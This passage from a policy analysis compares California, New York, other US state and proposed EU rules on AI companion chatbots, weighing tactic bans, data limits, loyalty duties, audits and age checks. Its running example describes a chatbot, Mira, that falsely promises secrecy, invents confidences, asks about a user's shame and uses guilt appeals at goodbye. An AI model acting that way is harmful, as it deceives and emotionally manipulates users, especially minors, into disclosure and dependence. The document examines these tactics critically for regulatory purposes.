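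| Disclosure that it is AI | When a reasonable person might be misled, and always to known minors | To everyone, at the start and at least every three hours | Required in all ten, with different timing |
| Minors | Break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content | No extra duties | Extra duties in all but Rhode Island |
| Manipulation | No general rule | No general rule | Usually "reasonable measures" to protect minors from emotional manipulation |
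| Users' data | No limits on collection or use | No limits on collection or use | Mostly parental control of privacy settings |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek penalties, which fund suicide prevention | Differs by state |

Whether a law covers general assistants matters because most people who confide in AI use them rather than dedicated companions. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), SB 243 exempts some video-game characters and chatbots that companies use solely for customer service. ChatGPT fits neither exemption and can clearly meet social needs, so it probably falls within the law. The Virginia commission concluded that it makes little sense for policy to separate companions from assistants that people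 use for companionship.

Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains that New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its unprompted emotional questions and its memory of earlier conversations. Both can lead people to disclose more, yet the law requires only regular reminders that the companion is software and a protocol for users at risk of suicide. Mira could meet both requirements and still ask Daniel about his shame every night.

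In February 2026, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed data protection among six common kinds of requirement in chatbot bills, but it is not among the four main principles that Tobey and colleagues found in the laws that passed.

Some states go beyond the common pattern. Washington requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. States emphasize minors for political as well as protective reasons. The Virginia commission notes that several states concentrated on children because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

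### California's second law

California replaced part of SB 243 within a year, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The new law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026).

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators who admit under-18s to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks, among other behaviours. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. Operators may not sell a child's data or use it for much beyond providing the service, safety and legal compliance. They may not use personal information from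 the chat to target adverts, though they may use an interest in a product that the child mentions during the session.

SB 1119 also defines dark patterns more broadly than California's privacy law does. Its definition covers any "design choice" that substantially impairs users' autonomy, which could include the way a chatbot talks. But the law bans dark patterns only in the interfaces for its own features and controls, such as parental settings. This ban prohibits an operator from hiding the memory switch behind confusing menus, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that coaxes a child into naming a parent's employer.

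Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over the listed behaviours, but only prosecutors can enforce the limits on data.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, when California statutes without another date normally take effect, but the main replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, young chatbot users in California will have fewer protections during those six months than they do now. The suicide protocol and the duty to correct users who might think they are talking to a human will remain.

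### New York's limit on reusing confidences

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans twelve features, including suggestions that the chatbot is human or has emotions, emotional appeals, flattery and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. It covers assistants as well as companions, but exempts those that can only discuss a narrow purpose such as customer service.

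Operators must treat users as minors until an age check shows otherwise, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. If Daniel lived in New York, this rule would protect him from Mira's emotional appeals only until he proved his age.

The most unusual provision bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned from the minor more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If a girl tells Mira on Monday that her parents are separating, Mira can't bring it up on Tuesday to make her feel understood or to ask for more. The provision restricts how the chatbot uses the information in conversation but doesn't stop the operator from asking for it or storing it.

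The New York provision also creates a serious safety risk. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts, and the law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn them. The same problem arises if a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts in one session and returns in another. SB 1119 makes an exception for safety, but the New York provision does not.

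The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The Business Council (2026), an employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the bill partly because it also let individuals sue. The final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### Europe's proposals

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it mainly as limits on children's social media accounts, but Article 14 covers chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse information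 from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it.

Roeingh's main criticism is that nobody knows where attachment ends and dependency begins. A teenager who talks to Mira every evening may be lonely, dependent or just fond of it, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The harm may also build up over months of messages that each look harmless, so a provider would struggle to test for it before launch.

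The KIDS Act creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law that could cover manipulative design for adults too, is further behind. In an undated commentary, *Protecting children's minds*, Telos expects the Commission's draft in December 2026 and parliamentary work through 2027. In an April paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that existing EU regulation of AI companions is insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act.

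### Which rules cover which moves

The table applies these rules to three of the moves in Daniel's conversation with Mira. Courts have hardly begun to interpret how the rules apply to chatbots, so the entries are judgments based on the rules' wording. The table omits the Digital Fairness Act because it has no proposed text.

| Rule | People protected | False promise of secrecy | Invented confidence | Guilt appeal at goodbye |
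|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | All ages | Yes | Possibly, if it would mislead a reasonable user | Unlikely |
| FTC Act, unfairness | All ages | Possibly, if the operator then shares sensitive data | Possibly, if the operator then shares sensitive data | Unlikely |
| California's consent rule | All ages | Only where the law requires consent | Only where the law requires consent | No |
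| GDPR | All ages | Yes, as unfair and misleading use of data | Possibly | No, unless it draws out data |
| EU directive on unfair practices | All ages | Yes, if it affects a consumer's decision | Possibly | Possibly, as undue influence |
| DSA, Article 25 | Users of public platforms | Rarely, because other EU law takes priority | Rarely | Rarely |
| AI Act, Article 5 | All ages | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |
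| SB 243 and New York's 2025 law | All ages | No | No, beyond notices that it is AI | No |
| The other ten state laws | Mostly minors | Not as a common rule | Partly, through bans on claiming to be human | Usually, for minors |
| SB 1119, from July 2027 | Minors | Not named | Yes, if it claims emotions | Yes, if it discourages breaks or claims emotions |
| S9051B, from January 2027 | Minors and users of unproven age | Not named | Yes | Yes |
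| KIDS Act proposal | Minors | Not named | If likely to create dependency | If likely to create dependency |

Adults are best protected against false promises of secrecy, because ordinary consumer and privacy law already covers lies about a product. They have much less protection against invented confidences, and American adults have almost none against guilt appeals. European adults could try invoking the directive on unfair practices.

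The newest rules for minors cover invented feelings and guilt but don't explicitly cover false promises of secrecy, although children can still rely on the general laws. S9051B bans a chatbot from encouraging a child to keep their conversations secret, but not from promising to keep the child's secrets. New York's attorney general could close this gap without new legislation, since the law lets the office add other features that deceive minors to those it bans.

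Some conduct falls outside nearly all the chatbot laws, even for children. S9051B bans unprompted questions about emotions, but it doesn't cover a factual question such as "which bank issued the card?" The teaser from the farewell experiment contains no emotional appeal or claim to have feelings. SB 1119 might cover it as discouraging a break, but an operator could argue that saying "one more thing" doesn't discourage the user from taking one.

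### Banning tactics or limiting data

A ban on named tactics is the easiest rule to check because an auditor can read a transcript and see whether the chatbot claimed to be sad, without having to prove what the company intended or whether the user became dependent. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports S9051B because the bill bans features that simulate companionship. The farewell experiment supports this kind of ban for guilt appeals.

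The main difficulty is wording. The term "flattery" could cover telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", another example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa relays. It is also unclear whether one unexpected reply would break New York's law. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may restrict homework help and coding tools, and says the vague language raises free-speech concerns. A narrower ban on false statements about who can see a conversation would avoid most of these problems, and there is little reason to limit it to minors.

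The main advantage of limits on collection and use is that they apply whatever the chatbot said to obtain the data, since a warm and honest companion can elicit as much as a manipulative one. They also require no proof of intent. Limits on use are easier to apply than limits on collection because officials can check whether the operator sold Daniel's messages or used them for advertising, without having to decide which questions a companion may ask. If SB 1119's ban on selling data covered adults, the buyers of a failed companion company would at least face a clear rule about its users' chats.

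But data limits do little against steering, since a chatbot can influence people without a stored profile. Memory limits also remove a feature many users value. Because memory increased disclosure only slightly in Google DeepMind's trial, these limits probably do more to stop a chatbot from exploiting what users have already told it than to stop users from disclosing more.

### Loyalty, audits and age limits

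A duty of loyalty would require operators to act in users' best interests when they design a chatbot or use what people tell it. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for such a duty in privacy law more generally. The duty could cover tactics that no legislator has thought of, such as making a companion ask slightly more intimate questions each week. It also suits a product that invites people to trust it like a friend.

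A duty of loyalty is also the vaguest of the remedies. A court would have to decide whether another hour with Mira serves Daniel's interests, and Daniel might disagree with the decision. Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to the related idea of "information fiduciaries" because company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that would harm users. A legislature could partly meet both objections by listing clear breaches, such as using a user's disclosure of debt to sell them a loan, but the duty would then look more like a ban on specific tactics.

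Mandatory audits would give outsiders evidence that only companies now hold. The Virginia commission notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which has not become law, would require independent audits and ban selling or sharing children's data.

SB 1119 requires only limited audits. Operators have until 1 January 2029 to complete the first one for existing chatbots, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many specialised companion makers, are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports on whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, but the public sees only a high-level summary. An operator could pass without anyone counting how often its chatbot makes false promises or asks for data it doesn't need, so a better law would require those counts.

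Age limits are the simplest protection for children, who may be least able to recognise when a chatbot has made up a secret to share with them. Members of the European Parliament have called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. But an age limit doesn't protect adults, and it shuts out teenagers who find it easier to tell a chatbot about abuse than a person.

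Age checks also collect data, often from everyone. A user who wants to keep their name from Mira's operator may first have to show an identity document or their face. New York tries to reduce this risk by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

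In California, an operator can skip the check by giving every user the protections meant for children. Memory would then be off and use limited to two hours a day until the operator actually knew that a user was an adult. The maker of a homework assistant might accept those terms, but a companion company whose customers want their companions to remember them probably wouldn't.
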